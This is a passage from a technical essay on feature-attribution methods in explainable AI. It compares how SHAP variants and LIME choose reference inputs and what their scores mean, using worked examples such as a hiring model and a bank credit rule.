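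It makes sense that warm weather attracts cyclists and extreme heat discourages them. Still, a correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, and correlations in the data are only indirect evidence about what the model does.

Because the weights depend on S, Neighbourhood SHAP does not use one fixed reference distribution, and Proposition 1 does not apply to it. One consequence is that a feature the model ignores can receive a score. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as references and σ = 1:

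| Features kept from the explained input (S) | Weight of (0, 0) | Weight of (1, 1) | Weighted average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.14 | 1 | 0.88 |
| first | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0.37 | 1 | 0.73 |
| both | – | – | 1 |

Adding the second feature changes the average by 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes last. Its score is therefore about −0.07, even though the model never uses it. Kernel SHAP would give it a score of zero. Measuring distance on all features for every S would fix this, because each reference would then keep the same weight.

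Users also have to choose a bandwidth and a distance measure. With a small bandwidth, the scores become unstable wherever there are few similar cases, and ordinary distances become less meaningful as the number of features grows. The nearest cases usually received the same decision, so Neighbourhood SHAP would mostly compare the bank's applicant with other rejected people. This is a drawback for someone contesting a decision, and Counterfactual SHAP avoids it by leaving those people out.

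### Choosing by what the explanation is for

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) lets the reference population depend on the questioner's goals. The questioner proposes several candidate populations, each defined by the outcome to contrast with, any features to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. For each candidate, the method calculates the scores, then determines which action the questioner would take after seeing them and how much benefit they would expect from it. It selects the population with the highest expected benefit.

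Two people with identical data can get different explanations if they are compared with different references. Watson imagines two such diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, for whom a model predicts the same rapid progression of the disease. Their references differ because Bert refuses to give up bread and pasta, while Ernie refuses to give up meat. In Bert's explanation, body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29, which favours a low-fat diet. In Ernie's, they score 43 and 67, which favours a low-carbohydrate diet.

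Watson's other main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Its training data and code are secret, so he trained a model to imitate its scores for violent crime. He compared high-risk defendants with 356 others who were at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants in the attribution scores for race was significantly larger than when he used the whole dataset for comparison.

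This comparison is sensible for an audit because it holds youth and a criminal record roughly constant. Watson's criterion for preferring it is less convincing. He imagines a young Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The defendant would gain 5 units if the program is biased and lose 1 if it is not. If the defendant assigns probability p to bias, the expected benefit of suing is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. Watson prefers the narrower population because it makes bias seem more likely, which raises the expected benefit. By the same reasoning, the defendant should prefer any population that makes the program look worse, even an irrelevant one, and the company's lawyers should prefer one that makes it look better.

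*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* raises a more practical objection: Watson's framework gives no concrete guidance on which populations to consider. A questioner's goals are a good reason to choose one comparison over another, as with Lodygin and the best goalkeepers. The questioner should choose the population before seeing its scores, so that the desired answer doesn't influence the choice.

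## Realistic and unrealistic alternatives

A composite input can be impossible even when it combines the features of two real people. Suppose a model uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and we compare a 40-year-old driver with a 12-year-old. One of the composites is a 12-year-old with a licence. The model still returns a number for this input, and that number is used to calculate the attribution scores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses the same two features to illustrate data that allow only some combinations of values.

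We could accept unrealistic combinations of feature values as experiments on the model, or we could fill in the missing features only with values that fit the ones we keep. The two approaches can give different scores when features are correlated, and researchers still disagree about which to use.

### Marginal and conditional expectations

Let S be the features we keep from the explained input x, let T be the remaining features, and let X be a case drawn at random from the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two definitions of the model's average output when only S is known:

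marginal expectation: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_T) ]

conditional expectation: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

We can picture the data as a spreadsheet with one past case per row. To compute the marginal expectation, we take every row, overwrite the columns in S with the explained person's values, and average the model's outputs. To compute the conditional expectation, we average the outputs for only the rows that already have the person's values in those columns.

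Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but Kernel SHAP computes the marginal one, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Two papers from February 2026 differ on which version is now standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant in recent work and that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the conditional version has become standard.

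Merrick and Taly's hiring model that recommends every man and no women shows the difference. In their data, 90% of the applicants are men, and so is everyone who lifts well. For a man who lifts well, the average outputs are:

| Features kept (S) | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| sex | 1 | 1 |
| lifting | 0.9 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. For the marginal expectation, we turn every applicant into a good lifter, but 90% of them are still men, so the average stays at 0.9. For the conditional expectation, we keep only the applicants who really lift well. They are all men, so the average is 1.

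With marginal expectations, lifting never changes the average, so sex scores 0.10 and lifting scores 0. With conditional expectations, each feature adds 0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both score 0.05. Merrick and Taly point out that these equal scores would mislead anyone checking the model for fairness, because the model uses only sex.

### Comparing states of information

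The conditional scores correctly measure how informative a feature is about the output, rather than whether the model uses it. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant should expect an output of 0.9. If they learn that the applicant lifts well, they can infer that he is a man and should expect 1. Lifting is therefore informative about the output, although the model ignores it. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe conditional Shapley scores as measuring how the expected prediction changes when we observe a feature's value.

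The foil then changes from another applicant to what an observer would expect with less information about the same applicant. The question becomes "why expect 1 now, rather than the 0.9 we expected before we knew anything?"

Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 doesn't cover conditional scores because it applies only when the references have fixed weights, and conditional weights change with the features we keep. The women who lift poorly, the men who lift poorly and the men who lift well have weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 when we keep no features, but 0, 0 and 1 when we keep lifting. No other fixed reference distribution would reproduce lifting's nonzero conditional score in the sex-only model, because lifting scores zero against every single reference and any average of those scores is also zero.

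A Shapley value can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues explain this by separating the model from the game. The Shapley value guarantees a score of zero for a player that adds nothing to any group. In the conditional game, lifting adds something to the empty group even though the model doesn't use it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Rozenfeld gives a formula for the size of the effect in a linear model, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ, the conditional score of the first feature is

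φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The marginal score of the first feature is β₁x₁. Suppose the model does not use this feature, so β₁ = 0, and let β₂ = 10, ρ = 0.8 and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The marginal scores of the two features are then 0 and 10, and the conditional scores are 4 and 6.

### The causal argument for marginal expectations

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model should identify what causes its output, and that conditioning is the wrong way to find causes. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. In causal theory, Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this difference. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where we observe X = x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if we set X to x ourselves.

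Applying this to people's features looks hopeless at first, because we would need to know how debt, income and missed payments affect one another. Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Higher debt may well cause people to miss payments, but typing a higher debt into the bank's form does not alter the field for missed payments. If we set the inputs in S by hand, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so

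E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_T) ],

which is the marginal expectation. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a model's inputs cause its output. On this view, Kernel SHAP's approximation was the right quantity all along, and attempts to "improve" it by estimating conditional expectations are a mistake.

Rozenfeld objects that, with two features, the conditional score averages the scores from two causal accounts, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. Both influences are inferred from correlation alone and may not exist. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, whereas the marginal approach has only practical problems. This argument is persuasive if we read the scores as claims about causes, but it does not apply if we want to know what each feature reveals about the output.

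Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree that explanations should rest on interventions, but want to intervene on features in the real world, where changing one can change others. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and does not use the season. Marginal scores are the same for a 13°C day in winter and a 13°C day in autumn, although that temperature is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

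Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model adds 10 rentals per degree and that the average temperature is 12°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 15°C in autumn. Both days then have a prediction 10 rentals above average.

| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal scores, either day | 0 | +10 |
| Season credited for its effect on temperature, winter day | −70 | +80 |
| Season credited for its effect on temperature, autumn day | +30 | −20 |

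Heskes and colleagues appeal to Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, since people would judge the day's temperature against what is normal for the season. But the last two rows describe the weather as well as the model, and computing them requires knowing that seasons affect temperatures, not the reverse. Heskes and colleagues also criticize conditional scores for being the same whichever way the causation runs.

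### The case for alternatives that could occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independent features can lead to very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features and report scores closer to the true Shapley values in several examples, where "true" means conditional. Janzing and colleagues would say that conditional values are the wrong target, and these accuracy results cannot settle the disagreement because they take that target as given.

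The stronger argument, made in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), is that splicing cases together gives the model "highly unrealistic inputs". The paper's example combines some pixels from one image of a handwritten digit with the rest from another, and the result is not a digit. The data manifold is the part of the space of possible inputs where real cases lie. To stay on it, the paper proposes either training a generative model to fill in missing features plausibly or training a second model to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs.

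A model's behaviour on cases that never occur may not matter to anyone, but marginal scores depend partly on it. Two models can therefore agree on every real case and still get different scores. This is odd if the question is why real people get the predictions they do.

No woman in the hiring data lifts well, so a rule that recommends everyone who lifts well gives the same output for every applicant in the data as a rule that recommends only men who lift well.

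| Rule | Marginal scores (sex, lifting) | Conditional scores (sex, lifting) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend anyone who lifts well | 0, 0.50 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Recommend men who lift well | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Recommend all men | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The first two rules must have identical conditional scores because conditional expectations use only the outputs for real applicants. But an auditor would want to know that the second rule turns down women who lift well and the first does not. Such women could exist even though the data contains none, unlike the 12-year-old with a licence. The argument for excluding unrealistic alternatives is much stronger for combinations that cannot exist than for ones that nobody happened to record.

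Conditional scores have an advantage in audits that treat a feature as influential if the model's other inputs can stand in for it, an approach Kumar and colleagues cite from Adler and others. The classic case is redlining, where a lender who never asks about race turns down whole neighbourhoods. In the hiring data, sex has a conditional score of 0.028 for the rule that recommends anyone who lifts well, because the rule favours men among these applicants. The marginal score for sex is 0 because the rule does not use it, and both facts may matter in court.

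According to Rozenfeld, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020 that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on purpose. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how the model works, such as the bank's applicant asking how it treated them. Conditional scores are "true to the data" and suit someone who wants to learn about relationships in the data, such as a medical researcher using a model to find out which measurements carry information about a disease. Sarpong and Commey advise stating which kind is used, since the two look the same on a chart.

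### Engineered features and duplicates

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because each option has a serious fault. Their example against marginal expectations is a dataset with an engineered feature, x₃ = x₁x₂, added to help the model learn.

Suppose the explained input is (2, 3, 6) and the reference is (1, 1, 1). If we keep the first two features and take the third from the reference, we get (2, 3, 1), which is impossible because the third feature must be the product of the first two. The model was not trained on inputs that break this rule, so the training data doesn't determine what it should output for them.

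Two models, one returning x₃ and the other x₁x₂, both output 6 for this input and 1 for the reference. They agree on every possible input, but against this reference the first model's scores are 0, 0 and 5, while the second's are 2, 3 and 0. Both sets of scores correctly describe their formulas, but which formula a trained network learns may be an accident of training. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) constructs a case where the data fill only a thin part of the input space and SHAP scores carry no information about how the model treats real inputs. LIME also produces impossible combinations because it samples features independently. Relying on unrealistic queries also leaves attribution scores open to manipulation.

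The example against conditional expectations uses a duplicate feature. The bank's stricter rule adds 30 points only to applicants with both missed payments and high debt. Suppose half of all applicants have each fault, independently, and the applicant being explained has both. The average number of points is 7.5 if we know nothing about the applicant, 15 if we know that one fault is present, and 30 if we know that both are. Each fault therefore adds 7.5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 11.25.

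Now the bank buys a second credit report, which lists exactly the same debts. The model and its predictions stay the same, but there are now three features to score:

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| Debt, first report | 11.25 | 5 |
| Debt, second report | – | 5 |
| Total | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The attribution to missed payments rises because either debt report alone reveals the debt. Payments now come first in only a third of the orders, where they add 7.5, and come after at least one debt report in the other two thirds, where they add 15. Their average contribution is therefore 2.5 + 10 = 12.5. Each debt report adds something only if it comes before the other one. It adds 7.5 in the third of orders where it comes first, and 15 in the sixth where it comes after payments but before the other report, so its average contribution is 2.5 + 2.5 =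 5.

Debt's combined score falls from 11.25 to 10, so adding the scores of debt and its copy does not restore the original result. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same model in which one feature is sensitive and another matches it perfectly. The audits would get different scores depending on whether they included the second feature. Marginal expectations avoid this if the model ignores the copy, which then scores zero and leaves the other scores at 11.25.

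Both problems have partial remedies. Aas and colleagues suggest explaining predictions by groups of dependent features, which would treat the two debt reports, or x₁, x₂ and x₃, as one item, but then we no longer learn which member of the group mattered. A method by Frye and others enters known causes before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much someone knows, or assumes, about those causes.

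Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. Exact scores require a separate distribution for every set of kept features, and few or no past cases may match the explained person on many features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* approximates these distributions with large models pretrained for tabular data. Even then, users may not know how much to trust the result. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two packages that estimate conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, do not supply confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper derives such intervals, but only for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, not for a single prediction.

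Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews. People who saw conditional scores had 1.58 times the odds of reporting higher confidence in their decisions compared with people who saw no explanation, but their odds of being right were almost the same (0.99 times). Marginal scores did not reliably improve accuracy either, but they raised the odds of higher confidence much less (1.11 times). The study approximated conditional expectations by giving nearby cases more weight, so better estimates might have a different effect.

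### What models do with unrealistic inputs

An input unlike anything in a model's training data is called off-distribution. Early worries about such inputs centred on why a model's confidence falls when we remove a word. The cause could be the lost information or just the strangeness of the new input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, found this objection too weak. For a given trained model, we know that its confidence fell because we changed the input. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on strange inputs depends largely on other things, such as its random initial weights.

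Their example is a language model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. If we remove the word by replacing it with a mask token, every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask. But the mask never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had no chance to learn what to output for it during fine-tuning.

They proposed showing the model such inputs during training. They doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. In tests on six text classification datasets with two language models of the time, this made the models more robust to missing words and greatly changed the measured quality of explanations. It helped much more than switching between five ways of removing words. But this training produces a new model, so it can't be used to explain one that a company already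 uses.

Work from 2025 tries to correct the outputs instead. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is correct in 70% of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.7. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured whether this still holds when an explanation method has replaced part of the input. They also proved that, for explanations of a model's overall performance, the measured value of a set of features S splits into three parts:

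value of S = baseline bias + information in the outputs about the correct label − calibration error.

The first part depends on the model's output when every feature has been replaced. The last part means a set of features can look unimportant just because the model is badly calibrated when given only those features.

Their method, ReCalX, adjusts the classifier's confidence according to the share of features replaced. It sorts altered inputs into bands by that share and, for each band, divides the network's raw class scores by a number called a temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme but never changes their order. Finding the temperatures took 200 validation cases with ten altered copies each per band. Ordinary temperature scaling uses a single temperature, fitted to unaltered inputs. The table shows the largest calibration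 error across bands for some of the classifiers, where 0 is perfect:

| Classifier | Replacement | Original | Ordinary scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ViT, photographs | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network, credit data | Average values | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| ResNet, credit data | Average values | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

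Ordinary scaling sometimes worsened calibration on altered inputs, so a model that is well calibrated on real inputs may not be well calibrated on altered ones. To test the explanations, Decker and colleagues removed the features with the highest Shapley scores from the data and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the model's loss by 24% when they were ranked by the original scores and by 33% when they were ranked by the ReCalX scores, so the features ranked highest after recalibration were more useful to the model. Explanations also changed less with ReCalX when the researchers slightly altered the input.

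Decker, Tresp and Buettner's *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier and shorter paper, compared explanations of 200 photographs with the areas that people consider important. For one classifier, DenseNet, the rank correlation between Shapley scores and these areas rose from 0.164 to 0.240. The improvement is clear, but the match is still weak, and a classifier need not rely on the same areas as people.

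The theory is less helpful for single predictions. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9, but the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4 because Shapley scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1. The case for recalibrating explanations of single predictions therefore depends on the experiments.

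Recalibration also changes what the scores mean. After ReCalX, the output for a half-covered photograph is closer to the probability that the original label is right, given what remains visible. That probability depends on the information left in the photograph, so the method moves closer to the conditional question. Someone who wants to know what the deployed model outputs for the covered photograph needs the output from before recalibration.

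### Attribution without altered inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and rule out altered inputs altogether. They define a valid attribution as one supported by the distribution of the data, which excludes LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP. Their method, DFAX, needs only a set of real cases and the classifier's predictions for them. The score of a feature is

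how common its value is among cases with the same prediction − how common it is among cases with other predictions.

For continuous features, DFAX uses a smoothed density estimate to measure how common a value is. The score is contrastive in the sense that it compares the cases the classifier put in one class with those it put in other classes.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images, explaining 100 cases from each. In the deletion test, they replaced features with random values, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the classifier's probability for its original prediction across the steps. In the insertion test, they restored features in the same order. DLIME, which fits a LIME-style surrogate to real neighbouring cases, was the best of the existing methods.

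| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.57 | 0.58 |

A further test on breast tumour data kept the half of 314 genes that each method ranked highest and replaced the rest with random values. The classifier's prediction of tissue type stayed the same for 95.6% of cells with DFAX and 79.5% with DLIME.

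These are large margins, but DFAX has the same limitation as conditional expectations. In the example of the hiring model that recommends all men, with simple frequencies instead of smoothed densities, 56% of the recommended applicants lift well and none of the rejected ones do. Lifting therefore scores 0.56 even though the model does not use it, while sex scores 1. DFAX would also give identical scores to any two models that make the same predictions on the data, including the pair of rules that differ only for women who lift well.

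Scoring each feature separately by how much its frequency differs between classes hides joint effects. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is present in half of all cases. Each feature is then equally common in both classes and scores zero, although together they determine the output.

The deletion and insertion tests run the classifier on inputs filled with random values, which Li and Ting's definition does not allow in an explanation. Li and Ting reply that the definition applies to building explanations, not testing them. But if a classifier's outputs for unrealistic inputs are irrelevant to explaining its predictions, it is hard to see why those outputs should be used to judge which explanation is best.

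## How LIME samples its neighbourhood and what its coefficients compare

LIME has no reference input that a user could inspect. What its coefficients compare depends on which artificial inputs LIME uses to fit its surrogate model, though people usually read the coefficients as showing how much each feature matters near the explained input x. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the version for numerical tables, with its default settings almost unchanged, and derived a formula for the values that the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows.

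### The default procedure for tables

LIME starts from a dataset, usually the model's training data, and works in five steps:

1. It divides each feature's range into four bins, each containing a quarter of the data.
2. To build an artificial input, it picks one bin per feature at random. Every bin has the same chance, and the choice for one feature does not affect the others.
3. Within each chosen bin, it draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The distribution's mean and spread come from the data in that bin.
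4. It marks each feature i with zᵢ = 1 if the new value is in the same bin as x's value, and with zᵢ = 0 if it is not.
5. It fits β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ to the model's outputs on 5,000 such inputs. Each input has the weight π = exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features whose bin differs from x's and ν is a setting called the kernel width.

The fit includes a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression), which makes almost no difference at the default settings.

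The surrogate uses only the marks, so LIME attaches each coefficient to a range, such as "debt above 50%". Any two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model of wine quality, where two inputs from the same bins had indistinguishable explanations.

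### The contrast in each coefficient

Suppose there is no penalty and the number of samples is very large. We can treat the weights as probabilities, so that an input with twice the weight counts as if LIME had drawn it twice as often. The weight is a product with one factor per feature:

π = a^(1−z₁) × … × a^(1−zₙ), where a = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

LIME picks the bins independently, and the weight factorises, so the marks z₁, …, zₙ are still independent after weighting. When the variables in a regression are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the same as if we had used that variable alone. For a variable that is always 0 or 1, this coefficient is the difference between two averages:

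βᵢ = (weighted mean output in x's bin of feature i) − (weighted mean output in its other bins).

We can check this against Garreau and von Luxburg's formula. With B bins per feature and c = 1/B + (1 − 1/B)a, they find

βᵢ = c⁻ⁿ { −[Bc/(Bc − 1)] E[πf] + [B²c²/(Bc − 1)] E[πzᵢf] }.

Each factor of the weight averages c, so the average weight is cⁿ. The share of the total weight that falls in x's bin of feature i is q = 1/(Bc). Let M₁ be the weighted mean output in that bin, M₀ the mean in the other bins, and M = qM₁ + (1 − q)M₀ the overall mean. Then E[πf] = cⁿM and E[πzᵢf] = cⁿqM₁. The two fractions in square brackets equal 1/(1 − q) and 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives

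βᵢ = (M₁ − M)/(1 − q) = M₁ − M₀.

A LIME coefficient is therefore contrastive. It compares two groups of artificial inputs, one with feature i in the same quarter of the data as x and the other with feature i in the remaining three quarters. In both groups, the other features vary over the whole range of the data, and neither side of the contrast is the prediction for x. The coefficient is an answer to the question "why does the model give higher outputs, on average, when this feature is in this range than when it is outside it?"

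### A rising model with a coefficient of zero

Suppose a feature's effect simply adds to the effects of the other features, and the mean outputs in its four bins are 2, 6, 9 and 7. If x is in the second bin, the coefficient is

6 − (2 + 9 + 7)/3 = 6 − 6 = 0.

The model's output rises from 2 through 6 to 9 in this part of the range, but LIME gives the feature no importance. For an input in the fourth bin, the coefficient is 7 − (2 + 6 + 9)/3 = 1.33, which is positive even though the output falls from 9 to 7 between the third and fourth bins. Changing the kernel width does not help, because the three other bins always have equal weight.

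Garreau and von Luxburg call this effect cancellation. They ran LIME on a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained an input near the middle of the range. LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins per feature, but all of them fell to nearly zero with five.

For a feature with a slope of 1 and a value of 0.1, LIME's coefficient is the mean of the bin containing 0.1 minus the average of the other bins' means. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so the coefficient is 0 − 0 = 0. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the coefficient is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.33. Comparing only the two middle bins would give 2.5 − (−2.5) = 5.

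If the value were −0.1, it would fall in a different bin and the coefficient would be −3.33. Two nearly identical inputs to a linear model can therefore get opposite explanations. Kernel SHAP multiplies the slope by the distance from the mean, so its scores for the same two inputs are 0.1 and −0.1.

### How local the default is

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75n), where n is the number of features. An artificial sample that shares no bin with x has m = n, so its weight is exp(−n/(1.5n)) = exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. LIME's code, in the file *lime tabular*, uses the smaller width 0.75√n, which makes this weight exp(−8/9), or about 0.41. In both cases, the farthest possible sample counts at least 40% as much as x, however many features there are.

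With ten features and four bins each, there are 4¹⁰ possible combinations of bins, just over a million. The chance that any of 5,000 random samples shares all of x's bins is about 1 in 200. The weights only raise the share of samples in x's bin of any one feature from 25% to 27%, so the default explanation is close to an unweighted comparison over the whole range of the data. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

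The distance measure is also crude because it depends only on whether each value falls in the same bin as x's, so a value just across a bin boundary counts as no nearer than one at the far end of the range.

### What the kernel width changes

Suppose that a quarter of the bank's past applicants earn less than $40,000, a quarter have missed a payment and a quarter have debt above 50%, and that LIME bins income and debt at these limits. Missed payments are a yes-or-no feature here, which LIME samples according to its frequency in the data. The applicant being explained is in the risky group for all three features.

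Low income always adds 10 points, so its coefficient is 10. The payments-and-debt rule adds 30 points if the applicant has missed payments, high debt or both. Without missed payments, it adds 30 points only when debt is high, which has a weighted probability of q, so it adds 30q on average. The coefficient for missed payments is the difference, 30 − 30q = 30(1 − q), and high debt has the same coefficient.

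| Kernel width | q | Income | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.30 (default in the code) | 0.31 | 10 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a wide kernel, the coefficient for missed payments measures their effect on applicants in general, most of whom have low debt. Narrowing the kernel limits the comparison to people who are otherwise like this applicant and would get the 30 points anyway. The last row is almost the same as the occlusion scores of 10, 0 and 0. The Shapley scores, 10, 15 and 15, lie between the extremes. Income is the least important feature at the default width and the most important at 0.5.

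The coefficients also do not sum to the difference between two predictions. At the default width they add up to 51.4, but the applicant's risk is 40 points above that of someone with none of the three problems.

The kernel width can even change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model has two features. Being in x's bin for feature 1 raises the output by 3 when feature 2 is also in x's bin, but lowers it by 2 when it is not. The coefficient of feature 1 is then 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, where q is the weighted share of samples with feature 2 in x's bin. This is −0.29 at the code's default width and 1.56 at a width of 0.5. At the default, LIME reports that feature 1 lowers the output, although it raises the output for inputs that share x's bin for feature 2. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a similar sign change in a model trained on the wine data, and call it worrying because users rely on the sign.

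They nevertheless recommend large widths and find the default satisfactory. In their experiments, the coefficients were stable at large widths but shrank to zero at very small ones, because the regression penalty dominates when nearly all the samples have tiny weights. Without the penalty, the coefficients at very small widths approach an occlusion-like comparison, as in the last row of the table.

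An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), weighted samples by Euclidean distance instead of counting bins. With those weights, a poorly chosen kernel width could make an important feature of a linear model disappear from the explanation. When LIME counts bins, the kernel width doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model, but the number of bins can still make them vanish.

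### Features that the model ignores or uses elsewhere

If the model ignores a feature, the model's mean output is the same inside and outside x's bin for that feature, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any bounded model. They also trained a model on the wine data without the last six features, and LIME gave those features coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. Conditional Shapley scores and Neighbourhood SHAP lack this guarantee. LIME has it because it samples features independently, which also creates off-distribution inputs.

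LIME can still credit a feature that the model uses only for other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model with a switch:

f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and f = a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ > 0.

For an input with a negative x₆, x₃ has no effect on the prediction unless x₆ changes too. But about half of LIME's samples have a positive x₆, and x₃ affects the prediction for those. If x₆ is positive as often as it is negative, the difference-of-means formula gives x₃ 48% of the coefficient it would have if the model always used it, and gives x₁ 52%. Shapley scores have the same problem to a lesser degree, at 25% and 75%, because x₃ counts only in the half of the orders where x₆ has not yet switched to its value in the explained input.

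Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure even under ideal conditions. Their criticism is fair if users want to know what the model did with this input. But the coefficient for x₃ is correct for the broader set of inputs that LIME covers, which lie on both sides of the switch.

Decision trees produce a similar effect because they divide the inputs into boxes and give each box its own output. Take a tree with two features that outputs 1 when both are in their top bins and 0 otherwise. At LIME's default width, the coefficients are:

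| Explained input | Model's output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features in the top bin | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Feature 1 in the top bin, feature 2 in the bottom bin | 0 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Both features in the bottom bin | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

In the second row, small changes to either feature would leave the output at 0, but feature 1 still gets almost two thirds of the coefficient it has inside the box, because the input lines up with the distant box along that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg found these artefacts in theory and in a trained tree, and call them misleading. They expect fewer artefacts when there are many features, since inputs then line up less often. They also suggest using a distance based on the actual values as well as the bins.

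### Variation between runs

LIME draws new samples each time it runs, so its coefficients vary. Garreau and von Luxburg usually repeated each explanation 100 times, and the coefficients clustered around the values their formula predicts. Their proof guarantees this only for very large samples, more than 10¹⁶ points for a model with ten features at the default settings, but 5,000 points were enough in practice.

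In the bank example with unlimited width, the coefficient of 22.5 points for missed payments has a standard error of about 0.3 points with 5,000 samples and 1.4 with 200. These errors are small, but debt has exactly the same true coefficient, so chance decides which of the two LIME ranks higher. Fixing the random seed would produce the same ranking each time, but the order would still be arbitrary.

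Narrow kernels make the noise worse because they give few samples much weight. Users must then choose between a stable answer about the whole dataset and an unstable one about inputs like x. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and the difficulty of choosing a width among LIME's limitations, and also names the distance measure as something users have to tune.

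LIME's default feature selection, which Garreau and von Luxburg turned off, adds another source of variation because noise can change which features LIME keeps. This choice should hardly affect the coefficients of the features that remain, since the marks are nearly uncorrelated.

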